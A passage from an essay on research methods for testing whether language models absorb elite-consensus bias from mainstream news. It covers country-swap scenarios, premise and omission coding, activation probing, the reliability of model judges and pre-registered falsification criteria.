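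Reading hundreds of articles is slow, so researchers would probably want a language model to label the sources. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 34 news articles in which people had marked 557 sourced statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the most statements, at 76.6 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at identifying the type of source, with 88.5 percent right among the statements it found. But the types were categories such as "named person" and "document", so identifying officials would take another step. The models were much worse at identifying why the reporter had included a source, for example because the source had witnessed an event, and the best model got only about 35 percent of these right. Current models are probably better, but researchers should check them in the same way.

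Missed sources matter most if the model misses some kinds more than others. Suppose a set of articles cites 100 official and 100 unofficial sources, and the labelling model finds 90 of the official sources but only 60 of the unofficial ones, perhaps because many of those are unnamed residents. The official share would appear to be 60 percent instead of 50. That error is as big as the difference the study is trying to detect. Vincent and colleagues got more complete results when they had models search for one type of source at a time, starting with anonymous sources, which were the hardest.

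The share of official sources doesn't show whether an article presents their claims as true, so coders should also record how it treats each claim. They should check that the sources exist too, because a model without search may invent them.

### Swapping the countries

Invented events make the cleanest matched cases. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country's forces commit an apparent crime against another. They swapped the countries and kept everything else the same, including neutral place names such as Eastville. Seven open models answered 5,600 pairs of prompts asking them to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one side. A judge model scored each pair of answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15 by adding up differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

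Two long answers will always differ a bit, so Abboud and colleagues also used fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than these controls, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.53 on the main pairs but 3.75 on the controls, so most of its apparent bias was general inconsistency.

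Refusals can distort the score in either direction. Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 percent of the main pairs. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, partly because it often refused both versions. A study of elite consensus should therefore report refusals separately.

The total score also measures how unequal the answers are, but not which country they favour. Both Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. Across all models, answers were most uneven for China and Taiwan, followed by Russia and Ukraine. To test for elite-consensus bias, researchers need to predict which countries the answers will favour. The propaganda model, for example, predicts gentler treatment of American allies than of rivals.

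One objection is that a model may treat Russia more harshly because of what Russia has done. Abboud and colleagues accept that country names can bring in such associations. Researchers can state the scenario's facts as certain, so that the model has no reason to use a country's record to judge what happened. They can also describe a fictional country as an American ally in one version and an American rival in the other. Suppose a model rates an attack's severity at 8 out of 10 when a real rival is responsible and 6.5 when a real ally is, a gap of 1.5 points. If the gap is 1.2 points with fictional countries, the real countries' histories explain little of it. If it falls to nearly zero, history probably explains most of it.

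Researchers should also use real cases, such as the murders of Popiełuszko and Romero, because invented events can't show which facts a model leaves out.

### Recording premises and omissions

To find a model's assumptions, researchers should ask it open questions such as "Why did this war start?" Before collecting answers, they would list the premises that leaders share and the well-supported challenges to them. They would then record whether each answer states a premise as fact, attributes it to someone, disputes it or leaves it out.

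Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions in a similar way to distinguish Russian from Ukrainian state media. From a list of 19, an algorithm repeatedly picked the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about which country an article came from. It most often picked whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia, using that question for 93.9 percent of the sampled articles. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The same method could find the premises that best separate mainstream outlets from critical ones, and researchers could then look for those premises in a model's answers.

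Those articles came from WorldStateMedia, the team's open dataset of the state and public media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. The dataset could supply official premises in 114 languages, as well as text for training experiments. But it leaves out private newspapers, so it can't represent mainstream American news.

A prepared list of premises will miss any that nobody thought of. *POW* (2025), a paper about the range of political opinions models will express, describes earlier research that looked for "tropes", phrases with similar meanings that models repeatedly use to justify their positions. Grouping a model's justifications in this way could reveal assumptions that the researchers share with it.

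A short answer leaves out nearly everything, so a test for biased omissions has to compare how often a model mentions similar events. Suppose an American ally and its enemy each committed a massacre in the same war, and the two massacres were about equally large and well documented. Suppose also that a model mentions the ally's massacre in 15 percent of its answers about the war and the enemy's in 45 percent. If the model describes both accurately when asked about them by name, ignorance can't explain the 30-point gap.

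Someone still has to decide which challenges to the consensus are well supported. A panel could do this before seeing any answers, using evidence such as court findings and official inquiries. It should include both people who accept the consensus and people who reject it. The list of challenges should also include popular claims from critical outlets that the evidence doesn't support, because a model that repeated them would be less accurate even if it seemed more independent.

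### Tracing a result to the news

If a chatbot shows a bias on these measures, researchers can compare different versions of it to find the cause. In the simplest case, with a single cause, the results would look like this:

| Cause of the bias | Base model | Assistant without search | Assistant with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Post-training | Not biased | Biased | Biased |
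| Search | Not biased | Not biased | Biased |

Real results will be less clear, because post-training can hide a bias without removing it. Base models often answer questions incoherently, so researchers should give every version of the model the same headline and opening paragraph and have it continue the article.

Researchers can test whether search affects a model's answers by switching it on and off, and could find out why by controlling which pages the model receives. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from different collections and asked which country owned various disputed territories. Giving the models state media articles made their answers less likely to match Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and more likely in 2. Wikipedia articles usually made a match more likely. A similar test for news would give the same model mainstream articles, critical articles or a mixture, and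 compare the premises in its answers.

Only the missing experiment, which would train copies of a model on different shares of mainstream news, can show whether a biased base model learned the consensus from newspapers or from other text. Researchers should train each copy several times with the articles in a different order, because two training runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models. If news is the cause, the bias should generally grow as the share of mainstream news rises.

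### Looking inside the model

Researchers could also look for signs of an elite consensus in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did this for partisanship, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each of the model's 32 layers represents a piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam trained a simple classifier to predict the politician's party from these numbers. The classifier's weights define a direction, and a tweet's position along it is the tweet's partisan score.

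At layer 18, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.945, meaning that the score correctly ranks a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, 94.5 percent of the time. On tweets held back from training, the AUC was 0.935. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, its answers were right only 64.4 percent of the time, although many of the tweets weren't political.

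Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model was writing. When the model completed the sentence "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for a "more equitable" system, and a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model also invented quotations from real politicians. But the method was quite imprecise. When pushed to the right on repealing Obamacare, the model listed medical charities that opposed repeal.

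Researchers could look for an establishment direction in the same way, using articles from mainstream and critical outlets instead of the tweets. Both groups would need to include left-wing and right-wing outlets, or the classifier might just find the partisan direction again. The articles should cover the same events in the same genre. Researchers should also test the classifier on outlets it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it could score well by recognising the house style of an outlet such as the Canary.

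Any model that has read both kinds of outlet may be able to tell them apart, so finding such a direction would not show that the model is biased. Researchers could learn more by checking where the model's own answers fall along the direction, and whether pushing the activations along it changes which premises those answers assume. Tam suggests comparing base models with their post-trained versions to find where partisan behaviour enters, and researchers could make the same comparison for elite-consensus bias.

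### Can a model judge another model?

Most of these measures involve thousands of answers, so a language model would probably do much of the scoring. If that model has learned the same consensus from the same news as the model being tested, it may score biased answers as unbiased.

There is plenty of evidence that models are unreliable judges of the news. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of outlets with NewsGuard's and finds that models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites another study that found a correlation of only 0.54 between ChatGPT's credibility ratings and those of human experts. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues had 26 models place about 1,000 articles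 on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles and 2.0 percent of far-right ones, compared with about 14 percent of either for random guessing.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, which they sometimes do. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), DeepSeek rated the BBC's and the Guardian's war coverage further left than Gemini did. But *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeats its analysis with four other models, including Grok and DeepSeek, and gets much the same results as with GPT-4o. These models also agreed with human coders about as well as GPT-4o did. This is reassuring about partisan slant, but the paper notes that the human coders might share GPT's bias.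 Using judges from the left and right would protect even less against an assumption that both sides hold.

Agreement between judges can also depend on whether they know who wrote a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. When no author was given, average agreement between the models was above 90 percent for every combination. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with the statements less. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when the supposed author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Judges should therefore not see which outlet or model produced a text.

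Abboud and colleagues were more careful than most in using a model as a judge. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 and tested no Claude models, so the judge never scored a model from its own family. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave higher scores but ranked the models in almost the same order. Hiding the countries' names from Claude changed its scores very little. Two people also scored 50 pairs, half chosen at random and half because they were likely to cause disagreement. On the random pairs, agreement was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

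Everyone involved may still share the same premise. One solution is to ask the judge narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular court ruling, instead of asking whether it is biased. Another is to plant premises in test articles and see how many the judge finds. Suppose it finds 60 of 100 planted establishment premises and 90 of 100 planted critical ones. If it then finds 30 of each in a model's answers, the raw counts are equal, but the better estimates are 30 / 0.6 = 50 establishment premises and 30 / 0.9 = 33 critical ones, assuming the judge raises no false alarms.

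### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Researchers should publish their predictions before collecting any answers, along with the results that would show they were wrong. The following would all count against the claim that models inherit elite-consensus bias from mainstream news:

- Copies trained on mainstream news rely on official sources and shared premises no more than copies trained on critical news or non-political text.
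- Models treat American allies and rivals alike in matched cases, or their differences don't follow the alliances.
- Answers leave out well-documented facts equally often whether those facts support the consensus or challenge it.
- Models from before an event trust official claims about as much as the evidence then available justified, and doubt the weak ones.
- A bias appears only after post-training or only with search switched on. This would still matter to users, but the model wouldn't have inherited it from news in its pretraining text.

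The study also has to be large enough that finding no difference would rule out one big enough to matter. With 385 independent sources per group, the margin of error on the difference in official sourcing is about seven percentage points, so a real difference of five points would still be quite possible even if the two groups looked identical. Getting the margin down to five points would take about 770 independent sources per group, and more once the researchers allow for clustering within articles.
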